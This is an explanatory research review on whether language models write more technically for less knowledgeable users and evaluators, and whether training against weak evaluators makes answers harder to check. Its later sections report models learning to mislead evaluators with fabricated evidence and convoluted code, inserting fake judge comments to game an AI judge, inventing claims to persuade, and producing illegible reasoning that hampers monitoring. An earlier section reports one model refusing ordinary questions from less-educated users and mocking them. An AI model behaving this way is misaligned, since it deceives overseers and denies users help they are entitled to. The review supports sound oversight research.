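These results give reason not to treat a lower grade level as proof that users understand more. They don't show that jargon is harmless, because reading ease is a poor measure of jargon and the conversations predate the complaints of 2026. Counting requests for clarification also misses users who misread an answer without noticing, or who give up and leave. Nor can the data separate an answer's effect on the user from the user's effect on the answer. If models write more simply for people who seem to know little, those people would receive the easiest text and might still ask the most questions.

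## Do models write more technically for users who know less?

Models generally write more simply for people who seem to know less. But they often don't simplify enough, and in ordinary conversations they may answer as if users knew more than they do. In some tests, people who seemed less educated also got less accurate answers, which is a separate problem from technical wording.

### A vector for expertise

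Fuentes and Mueller ran the closest test, on three small post-trained models: Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and Meta's Llama-3-8B. GPT-5 wrote 100 questions for each of 20 occupations, covering what people might ask at every stage from apprentice to veteran.

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. Fuentes and Mueller gave the models sentences in which people described themselves as experts or as novices. They averaged the numbers at one layer for each group and took the difference:

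```
e = average for expert sentences − average for novice sentences
```

This difference, e, is the expertise vector. It is the direction in which the model's representation moves when a user claims to know more. A prompt's expertise score, E, measures how far its representation h lies in that direction:

```
E = (h · e) / |e|
```

Real representations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the expert sentences average (5, 6) and the novice sentences average (2, 2). The expertise vector is the difference, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A prompt represented as (2, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.

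Researchers can also change the representation while the model is writing, which they call steering:

```
h_steered = h + α × e
```

In the example, setting α to 1 moves the prompt to (5, 5) and raises its score from 2 to 7. A negative α moves it toward the novice end. The prompt's wording stays the same, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from the steering.

Fuentes and Mueller report that steering Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B toward expertise raised the reading level of their answers and steering away lowered it, with effects that varied by occupation. In one example, a developer asks what to include in a first pull request (a proposed change to shared code). When steered toward the novice end, the model begins by explaining that a pull request "is a way to propose changes to a project", but when steered toward the expert end, it skips the definition and calls the request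 "a significant milestone". That phrase is grander but no more technical, so a higher reading level doesn't always mean more jargon.

The vector also affected decisions that required almost no writing, which suggests that it has something to do with competence, not just writing style. When Gemma-2-2B gave yes-or-no verdicts on résumés for an IT job, it accepted 49.6% of them without steering, 74.6% when steered toward expertise and 24.8% when steered away from it. The link to competence is less clear in Llama-3-8B, where rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones.

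### Education and income

In steering experiments, researchers directly alter a model's representation of the user. To test the effect of users' own statements, Fuentes and Mueller added a short description to each question, such as "I'm a college graduate" or "I never attended college", and collected about 10,000 answers for each description.

All three models wrote at a higher reading level for college graduates than for people who hadn't attended college, and for adults than for children. A considerate human writer might do this too. Adults use shorter and more common words with young children, and Fuentes and Mueller expected models to adjust similarly.

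In most of the occupations, the models also wrote at a lower reading level for users who described themselves as "low income" than for those who wrote "high income". Income doesn't measure knowledge of carpentry or nursing, so here the models were relying on a stereotype. Differences by race and gender were much smaller. The gaps generally narrowed when the user also stated an occupation relevant to the question.

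The income gap doesn't seem to come entirely from the expertise vector. Gemma-2-9B had high expertise scores for low-income users, which on their own should have led to harder text.

Fuentes and Mueller also tested the base versions of the models. The differences in reading level by age and education were larger after post-training, and the difference by income appeared only then. Post-training seems to have made these models simplify for people who appear to know less, which contradicts the claim about adjustment to the reader. This result doesn't rule out an effect of uninformed raters, since they could also reward technical language most when a question sounds expert.

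The experiment has several limits. The models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the assistants most people use. Their answers stopped after 100 tokens, so the scores cover only the opening of any longer reply. Both formulas behind the reading-level score can miss jargon made of short, everyday words. A model could lower its score for a novice by writing shorter sentences while leaving every specialist term unexplained.

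### Cues in the wording of a question

Most people don't state their education when they ask a question, but their wording may reveal it. Gobara, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Do LLMs Implicitly Determine the Suitable Text Difficulty for Users?*, tested whether models adjust their answers to such cues. They took 1,000 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, and measured whether harder questions got harder answers. The prompts contained only the question, with no description of the user.

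The table gives the rank correlation between the reading ease of questions and of their answers. A higher correlation means that easier-to-read questions more consistently get easier-to-read answers.

| Writer | Base model | Chat or instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | – | 0.50 |

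The correlation was 0.43 for the answers people had written on the site, so several models matched the difficulty of the question more closely than people did. Post-training strengthened the correlation in all four pairs, while increasing model size had little effect.

But not every kind of post-training had this result. Starling, which was made by training OpenChat with rewards based on GPT-4's judgments, scored 0.28, while OpenChat scored 0.36. Starling's answers were also about four times as long as people's, so they may have contained a lot of irrelevant text.

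The correlation is weaker evidence of adjustment than it looks, because some questions need technical answers whoever asks them, and answers often repeat terms from the question. Fuentes and Mueller avoided this problem by keeping the question fixed.

Gobara and colleagues also had models supply the teacher's next line in 260 online language lessons. The relationship was much weaker there, at 0.16 for the real teachers and 0.30 for a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and it was negative for several open models. Short, chatty messages give a model less information and make reading-level formulas less reliable.

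### Simpler, but still too hard

Even if a correlation shows that a model simplifies its writing for some readers, those readers may still be unable to follow it. For example, a model might write at a twelfth-grade level for experts and a tenth-grade level for novices, but a novice who reads at an eighth-grade level would still struggle.

In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) found this pattern when they told models whom to write for. They collected 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change color in the fall. Four models wrote separate answers to each question for adults whose education had ended at elementary school, high school and graduate school, plus one answer with no stated audience. The table gives the average Flesch Reading Ease scores, where higher means easier.

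| Model | Elementary school | High school | Graduate school | No audience stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 57.6 | 42.4 | 30.7 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 34.4 | 34.6 | 31.0 | 30.9 |

Three of the models wrote more simply for less educated readers, and the DeepSeek model's writing hardly changed. But even the easiest average in the table indicates text that is far too hard for someone with an elementary education, which Joshi and colleagues defined as covering material up to about fourth grade. A text for a fourth-grader would normally score above 90, and scores from 50 to 60 usually indicate the last years of high school.

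The scores also varied widely from question to question. For GPT-4, the standard deviation was about 14 points, while the gap between the elementary and high-school averages was only 8. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen elementary explanation would be harder than a randomly chosen high-school explanation of a different question about a third of the time.

When the prompt stated no audience, Llama and Qwen wrote at nearly the same level as they did for graduates, and GPT-4's level fell between those of its high-school and graduate versions. Users who give no sign of what they know may therefore get text that suits a well-educated reader.

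People's judgments were consistent with the scores. Participants acting as educators read GPT-4's explanations of 400 questions and guessed the level each was written for. The majority guess matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. For explanations that the researchers had found on the web for 40 of the questions, it matched 79% of the time. Participants thought most of GPT-4's explanations were written for high-school readers.

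GPT-4 also wrote too simply for some experts. In another study, Joshi and colleagues asked adults whether an explanation taught them something new that connected with what they already knew. People with graduate degrees in physics said GPT-4's graduate-level explanations did this for only 19% of questions. GPT-4 seems to have stayed too close to a middle level, which was too hard for people with little schooling and too basic for specialists.

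*RephQA* (2025), a test of health answers, set a stricter target by asking models for a sixth-grade reading level and no medical jargon. Most models struggled to reach it and often wrote harder text than requested. They could make an answer easier to read, but they couldn't reliably produce a particular reading level, and they sometimes left out qualifications when they simplified.

### Newer models and requested audiences

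More recent models usually write less technically for audiences who know less, at least when the audiences differ greatly in knowledge. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) gave models 98 expert-written scientific questions and answers and asked them to rewrite each answer for a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and an expert. Panigrahi and August measured jargon as the share of words missing from the Dale-Chall list of familiar words, so the measure includes any unfamiliar word, not only specialist terms.

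| Model | Jargon rose from child to teenager | Jargon rose from graduate student to expert | Jargon rose at all four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 37% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 69% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 100% | 93% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 98% | 64% | 47% |

The models almost always used more unfamiliar words for a teenager than for a child. Their mistakes were mostly at the expert end, where GPT-5.1 usually used fewer unfamiliar words for the expert than for the graduate student.

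The models did worse when the five audiences ranged only from a college student to a senior researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning increased jargon at every step for 46% of questions, and GPT-5.1 did so for 5%. Panigrahi and August present such results as a sign of unreliable control, but the criterion is strict, since five different values in random order would be increasing only once in 120 tries. The models clearly adjust to the requested audience, though they don't distinguish finely between advanced readers.

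The results show the direction of each change but not whether a child could read the version written for a child. These models all came out in 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

In a smaller study by Panigrahi and August, 16 people, mostly from scientific backgrounds, used a chatbot to learn about unfamiliar topics. Thirteen found its answers inconsistent in difficulty, and seven sent a follow-up message describing the level they wanted. One participant reported "a misalignment" between their sense of what they understood and the chatbot's interpretation of it. People can correct this by asking for a simpler version, but only once they realize that the wording is the problem, not the subject.

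### Novices in real conversations

People talking to a real assistant rarely specify an audience. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, studied 25,033 English conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, from June 2024. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each conversation in three ways, using a five-point scale from novice to expert:

- how much the user seemed to know, judging only from the user's messages
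- how much expertise Copilot's replies displayed
- how much the replies seemed to assume the user knew

It labeled 63.9% of users as novices, 5.2% as proficient and 1.6% as experts, but labeled 77% of Copilot's replies as proficient or expert. In 57.4% of conversations, the replies seemed to require more knowledge than the user had shown, and in only 4.2% they seemed to require less.

The scale makes the evidence that Copilot wrote above its users' level look stronger than it is. Nobody can rank below novice, so any mistake about a novice counts as an overestimate. Only about 36% of users ranked high enough for Copilot to underestimate them, and it underestimated about 12% of them. A labeling error by GPT-4 Turbo would also push most novices' scores up, because those scores can't go down.

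A reply can be labeled "expert" without containing jargon, because the label describes the knowledge in the reply. An expert can explain in plain words why a potassium supplement may be dangerous with certain blood pressure drugs. The 77% figure therefore shows that Copilot usually came across as knowledgeable, but not that its language was too technical. The overestimation figure is more relevant to how technical the language was, but it also depends on how much background the replies left out.

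The study doesn't compare Copilot's replies to the same question from a novice and an expert, so it can't show whether Copilot simplified for novices. Its findings are compatible with the experiments in which models did simplify, because a model can write more simply for a novice than for an expert and still assume too much knowledge.

### Do novices mind?

Palta and colleagues found that conversations scored higher on satisfaction when Copilot's replies displayed more expertise, whatever the user's level. Scores fell when a reply showed less expertise than the user had. These results might seem to suggest that people who know less reward expert-sounding text.

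However, the satisfaction scores came from a GPT-4 model that looked for signs of satisfaction in the conversation, not from users. The same family of models judged both expertise and satisfaction, so a bias toward expert-sounding replies could produce a link between the two scores. More expert replies may also have been more correct.

The relationships were also weak. The gap between the user's expertise and Copilot's accounted for about 11% of the variation in satisfaction, and underestimating the user accounted for about 3%. For simple tasks, such as recalling or understanding a fact, the expertise gap was almost uncorrelated with satisfaction (−0.04). For complex tasks, the correlation was −0.29, so satisfaction tended to fall as the user's expertise rose relative to Copilot's.

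Novices and beginners wrote more when Copilot replied at a novice or beginner level, while proficient and expert users wrote more when its replies were proficient or expert. Palta and colleagues treat the number of words a user writes as a sign of engagement, and by that measure the results favor matching the user's level. But users also write more when they have to ask again, and Wang and colleagues count repeated requests as a sign of difficulty in their study of finance and health conversations. Longer conversations might reflect either interest or confusion.

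### Less accurate answers

A model could also give a less educated user a worse answer without making it harder to read. In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested for this by describing the user as "very educated" or "very uneducated" before asking questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Models tended to endorse more falsehoods for the apparently less educated user. But Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara point out in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) that the models weren't publicly available and that the study didn't report results without a user description. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the educated user got better answers than usual or the uneducated user got worse ones.

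Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared how GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered users who differed in education, English proficiency or country. They gave each model the 817 questions in TruthfulQA and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, all multiple-choice, and put a short biography of the user before each question.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for less educated users than when given no user biography, and the differences were statistically significant. On the science questions, Claude's accuracy clearly fell for less educated users, while GPT-4's fell only slightly, which may have been due to chance. Accuracy fell most for less educated users who also weren't native English speakers.

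Refusals explain part of Claude's result, since the researchers counted a refusal as a failure to answer correctly. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. The other two models refused these users no more often than usual. In one refusal, Claude described a question's terminology as technical and "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

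The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. This language was insulting but not more technical, and some of it imitated broken English or a rural accent.

The questions were multiple-choice, so the experiment measured accuracy and didn't compare how technically the models wrote. Language models wrote many of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these were probably caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. They suggest that raters who know little about a topic may have rewarded answers that confirmed their beliefs, but they didn't test this.

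### Accuracy in later tests

No published study appears to have repeated this experiment on models from 2026. Later studies of related questions don't show a consistent disadvantage for less educated users.

*Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) found a difference in the opposite direction. It tested ChatGPT-4o and a smaller medical model on predicting harmful drug reactions, with 25 descriptions of the person involved. ChatGPT-4o was less accurate for highly educated people, and the medical model was less accurate for people with postgraduate education than for those with less schooling. Predicting a drug reaction is very different from rejecting a popular misconception, so the task may explain why these results differ from those on TruthfulQA.

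*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, in which 13 models answered ordinary benchmark questions with and without a profile of the user. The ten-part profile included education, age, profession and health. None of this should change the answer to a mathematics problem, but adding a profile consistently reduced accuracy. Irrelevant facts about a user can therefore make answers worse. The results don't show whether less educated users lose more accuracy than others, because they cover whole profiles and don't separate out education.

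The wording of a question can have a larger effect. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with questions written in ordinary English and in the English of people with other first languages. ChatGPT-5.2 answered 85.7% of the ordinary questions correctly, but only 73.7% with wording typical of French speakers and 68.8% with wording typical of Arabic speakers. Typing errors reduced accuracy further.

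These drops are large, and they affect people who may already find it harder to check an answer written in English. But the experiment changed the wording of the question, not a description of the user. The model may have misunderstood the new wording or lacked a detail that the rewording removed, without treating the user as less competent. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the standard wording and adding only a statement that the user is still learning English.

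### Telling a model who will judge it

In all of these experiments, the person who seems to know little is the user or another person described in the question. This report is about evaluators, who may be different people. No published experiment seems to have measured how technically a model writes when it is told that its evaluator is a novice or an expert and the user stays the same.

The closest work tests a language model as a judge rather than a writer. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared a model's judgments of answers about diet and mental health with those of lay people and specialists. With its default instructions, the model agreed with lay people 80% of the time. When told to judge as an expert, it agreed with lay people less often (76%) and with specialists more often. A language model can therefore shift its standards toward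 those of a particular kind of evaluator, but this result doesn't show whether it would also change its own writing to suit one.

A direct test would specify how much both the user and the grader know. The prompt could say that a cardiologist asked the question and someone with no medical training will grade the answer, or that a patient asked it and a cardiologist will grade it. Researchers would also need the two cases in which the user and the grader know about the same amount. They could compare answers to the same user under different graders. Harder text for the novice grader would support the idea that models write more technically when their evaluator knows less, while simpler text would mean that the model treats the grader as another reader to help.

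If the grader's knowledge made no difference, raters who know little could still have made the model's writing more technical for everyone during training.

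## Does training against a weaker evaluator make answers harder to check?

Training a model to get a weak evaluator's approval can make its wrong answers harder to catch. But when training also rewards correct answers, a weak evaluator can lead the model to write more clearly. Nobody seems to have measured whether a less knowledgeable evaluator makes the writing more technical.

### Training on approval

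In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to convince people that wrong answers are right. For reading comprehension, they used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. For programming, they used APPS, whose problems come with 34 tests on average, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

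Wen and colleagues trained small models on three rewards. Two were reward models for reading comprehension, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. The third, for programming, imitated the way people check code. People in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests in APPS. This reward correlated more strongly with people's verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

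People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For reading comprehension, 35 freelancers could read the passage and had three minutes per question. For programming, ten students with Python experience could run each program and had ten minutes to judge it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Reward in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
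|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose each time, but correctness barely changed. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases of 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 in the last don't come from a change in which questions it failed. After training on the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so the decline wasn't due to less effort.

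Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. For reading comprehension, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, because training had rewarded only the choice of answer, not the explanation.

Before RLHF, a model defending a wrong answer might start by arguing for one answer and end by arguing for the other. After RLHF, the models' arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. In one argument, a model made up figures on the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

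After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, and its clearer structure made its mistake easy to find.

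These measures cover code structure, not how technical the language is, and Wen and colleagues didn't measure jargon or reading level in the written arguments. Their examples show more convincing fabrications and smoother logic, which can persuade people without technical language.

### What the reward model couldn't see

The reading comprehension results depend on an unusual training setup. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, not the passage. They could therefore reward a plausible argument without being able to check it against the passage.

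The model being trained had a similar problem. The software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, which by GPT-4o's estimate removed information needed to find the right answer in about 86–88% of cases. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its score only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

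Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the general reward model. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B and had it reason before choosing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They conclude that the missing text caused all of the original reward hacking, in which a model's score rises while its real performance falls.

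Chandna and colleagues' own follow-up doesn't quite support that conclusion. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall, so by their definition the reward hacking was still absent. The newer model or the reasoning step must have made some difference. A model could also become more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, and they didn't ask people to judge the new answers.

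*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article. They also note that common training software cuts off long inputs.

The first point is reasonable because real raters often lack the information they need. But even a hurried rater can look up a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. The point also doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. The reading experiment is best understood as a test of an extremely weak evaluator that can't check anything, and it provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has the same effect.

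The programming result is stronger because the two simple tests could at least reject some wrong programs. However, training limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code, just as pressure for brevity may explain models' compressed prose. Training also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect, but they didn't repeat the programming training.

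### Training with a verifier that learns the truth

A model's answers can also become hard to check when no person or reward model judges them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy improved, but its solutions worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. They also grew longer, so pressure for brevity can't explain why they became hard to follow.

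In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, giving them 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They collected 15,983 judgments, and people made nearly twice as many errors on more optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

Kirchner and colleagues then added a much smaller model, the verifier, to judge the solutions. The larger model, the prover, had to write solutions that convinced the verifier. These had to be correct when the prover was in its helpful role and wrong when it was in its sneaky role. At the start of each training round, a new verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including wrong ones that had fooled earlier verifiers. The prover then trained against it.

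Let V be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at that problem. In the helpful role, the reward was:

```
reward = +V   if V > 0 and the answer is right
         −V   if V > 0 and the answer is wrong
         −1   if V ≤ 0
```

A correct solution with a V of 2 earns 2 points, and an equally convincing wrong one loses 2. A correct solution still loses 1 point if it is less convincing than average. The sneaky role reverses the rewards for convincing solutions, so wrong ones earn points.

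Over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and more of them were correct. Solutions written in the sneaky role became harder for people to judge, which suggests that solutions that fool a small verifier can also fool people. However, the evidence on sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study with only ten evaluators, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have improved with practice or grown tired.

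The method produced clearer solutions, but OpenAI reports that it improved performance only half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively.

Much of that loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Kim and Lee trained one model to solve the problems and a second to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them, without changing the answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the rewritten solutions got 56.9% right, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained in roughly the original way. The single model had no space to reason before writing its proof, which may have exaggerated the difference. The rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

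### Approval with and without correctness

Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for winning approval from evaluators that couldn't reliably detect errors, while Kirchner and colleagues rewarded approval only when the answer was correct. To see why this difference matters, suppose a model gets half its answers right and can write in one of two styles. A plain style exposes mistakes, and a polished style hides them but makes right answers slightly harder to follow.

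| Style | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reward for any approval | Reward for approval of right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Polished | 85% | 70% | 0.775 | 0.425 |

The last two columns give the average reward per answer, with one point for each approval that counts. If every approval counts, the polished style earns a higher reward because it gets more wrong answers accepted. If only approvals of right answers count, the plain style earns a higher reward, even though the evaluator is just as weak.

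With these acceptance rates, polish increases approval as long as the model is right less than about 89% of the time. Training on approval alone therefore encourages polish most on problems the model usually gets wrong. Jargon could be one form of polish if an evaluator treats it as a cue, as in the toy model of a rater, but fabricated statistics would work the same way.

Retraining the verifier also makes impressive wording less useful. If a phrase often appears in wrong solutions, the next verifier can learn to ignore or penalize it, whereas a fixed reward model can't.

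Kirchner and colleagues also retrained the verifier while rewarding the prover only for the verifier's approval. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy in judging solutions didn't improve significantly. This fits the idea that the prover's reward has to depend on correctness too, although the human data come from the same flawed pilot.

Ordinary RLHF is closer to the approval-only case. The prover-verifier method needs problems with known answers, which exist for school mathematics but not for most questions people ask an assistant.

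### Changing the judge's strength

Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier while keeping the prover the same. Training worked similarly for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. Within this range, larger verifiers were harder to fool.

A verifier with only a ten-thousandth of the compute was too weak, and the prover's solutions degenerated. When asked for the age of a girl's father, the prover began one solution with empty preliminaries, such as "Let us introduce some useful notations to explain about some useful labels", and its final answer was that he had paid 385 dollars.

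Of these experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the jargon hypothesis, because the text imitates formal mathematical writing without its content. But the text is a single sample, and Kirchner and colleagues didn't count such language. They also can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. A verifier as large as the prover led to poor legibility too, so a stronger evaluator didn't always produce clearer text. They suspect the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes because the two were so similar.

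In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) compared judges of different strength using more capable models. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each answer was correct, and the reward was the share of votes in favor. They kept the judge fixed and used the known answers only to measure the results.

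The model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It used authoritative language, skipped steps and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. It also inserted comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained these comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

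Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The model exploited this judge sooner, using similar tricks, such as stating "The judge is convinced". The weaker judge therefore sped up the decline in this experiment, but there is no sign that it made the model's style more technical. Kenton and colleagues described style qualitatively and didn't measure register.

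Adding a critic, which earned points when the judge rejected an answer, kept the standard judge reliable for much longer. The weakened judge also needed a round for the model to reply to the critic. These extra rounds improved accuracy but didn't make the exchange more honest. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and put its claims in bold and capitals, and the model responded similarly.

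Being hard to convince doesn't protect an evaluator either. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained only to change a listener's beliefs.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* reports that after 100 training steps, the models used false information in 73% of cases with a neutral listener and in nearly all cases with a stubborn one. On one test set, fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six when the listener was stubborn. The two listeners differed in how willing they were to change their minds, not in what they knew. Resistance helps only if the listener resists false claims more than true ones.

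### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained one copy of a model on experts' ratings and another on novices' ratings, then compared how technically the two copies write. Wen and colleagues list the lack of evaluators with different abilities as a limitation of their study.

The people in these experiments also mostly lacked time rather than knowledge. The programming evaluators knew Python, and most adults can follow grade-school math. Jargon could affect novices, who may not understand technical terms however long they have, very differently from hurried experts, who may miss an error but will recognize the terms.

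Researchers could start with MultiPref, which includes choices made by experts and by crowdworkers. They could train one reward model on each group's choices, then train a copy of the same language model against each reward model. They could then compare how much jargon the copies use and ask both novices and experts to find the errors in their answers.

People would have to do at least some of that checking. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers define legibility inconsistently, and that reasoning can seem coherent at each step but leave gaps that only a strong model can fill. A capable AI judge might therefore rate an answer as clear even though a novice couldn't follow it.

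On questions with known answers, another pair of copies could earn reward only when an answer was both preferred and correct. If novice ratings made the writing more technical only without this requirement, the cause would be rewarding approval without checking correctness. If they made it more technical even with the requirement, novices' preference for technical language would be enough to cause the change.

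## What does this mean for people who must check models that know more than they do?

People increasingly rely on answers from models that they don't know enough to produce themselves, and some of them have to decide whether those answers are right. Researchers call the problem of judging such answers correctly "scalable oversight." "Scalable" refers to the hope that a method will keep working as models improve, even if the people judging them don't.

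Technical language can make a model's answer harder to check by hiding gaps in the reasoning and by making evaluators think they understand it when they don't. Cruz and Lombrozo found signs of both in experiments with lay readers. False confidence may do more damage than confusion, because evaluators who know they don't understand can ask a follow-up question or call an expert.

### What a higher false positive rate costs

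Suppose a share w of a model's answers are wrong. Evaluators accept a share f of the wrong answers (the false positive rate) and a share a of the right ones. Then:

```
share of accepted answers that are wrong = w × f / (w × f + (1 − w) × a)
```

In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the false positive rate (the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted) rose from 29.6% to 47.9% after the model was trained on an imperfect reward. Suppose that half of 1,000 programs are wrong and that evaluators always accept 80% of the right ones. Before training, they accept 400 right programs and 148 wrong ones, so 27% of the programs they accept are wrong. After training, they still accept 400 right programs but also about 240 wrong ones, so 37% of the programs they accept are wrong. The table gives the same calculation for all three experiments.

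| Training reward | Accepted answers that are wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, two simplest tests | 27% | 37% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 34% | 45% |
| Reading, general reward model | 37% | 47% |

Accepting every answer would give 50%, so by the end the evaluators who read the answers do little better than that. The 80% is an assumption, but with 70% or 90% instead, each increase is still about 10 or 11 points.

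A more accurate model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If only a tenth of the programs are wrong, the share of accepted programs that are wrong still rises from about 4% to 6%.

The calculation assumes that the measured rates apply to all wrong answers. It shows the harm from answers that are harder to check, whether or not jargon is the reason.

### Jargon in a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply. Developers search this reasoning for signs of trouble that might not show in the reply, such as a plan to cheat on a task.

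Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, describes the model's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with "more jargon and difficult language". Rare passages were almost completely illegible. Some people who tried the model before its release also complained that its writing was dense and that it explained less of what it was doing.

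The most extreme examples come from training, where Anthropic found that the model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis in a few kinds of long task. It would start a card puzzle in ordinary language and end in strings of card names, arrows and skulls, with terms such as "chunk-cap" and "rotator-slot". It typically returned to more normal language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

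The jargon fits better with training that rewards results whether or not a person can follow the steps than with an attempt to impress an evaluator, because it appeared where the model wasn't addressing anyone. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, for example, the math solutions became unintelligible.

Later models haven't become steadily harder to read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes a score for "illegible thinking", or reasoning that is hard to follow and unlike a person's. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5, released in July, but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. The scores come from about 4,100 simulated investigations judged by Mythos 5, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much a person would understand.

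According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), testers found that the November models communicate more clearly than earlier Fable and Mythos models. This finding is about communication in general, so it doesn't show whether the November models' reasoning text became easier to read.

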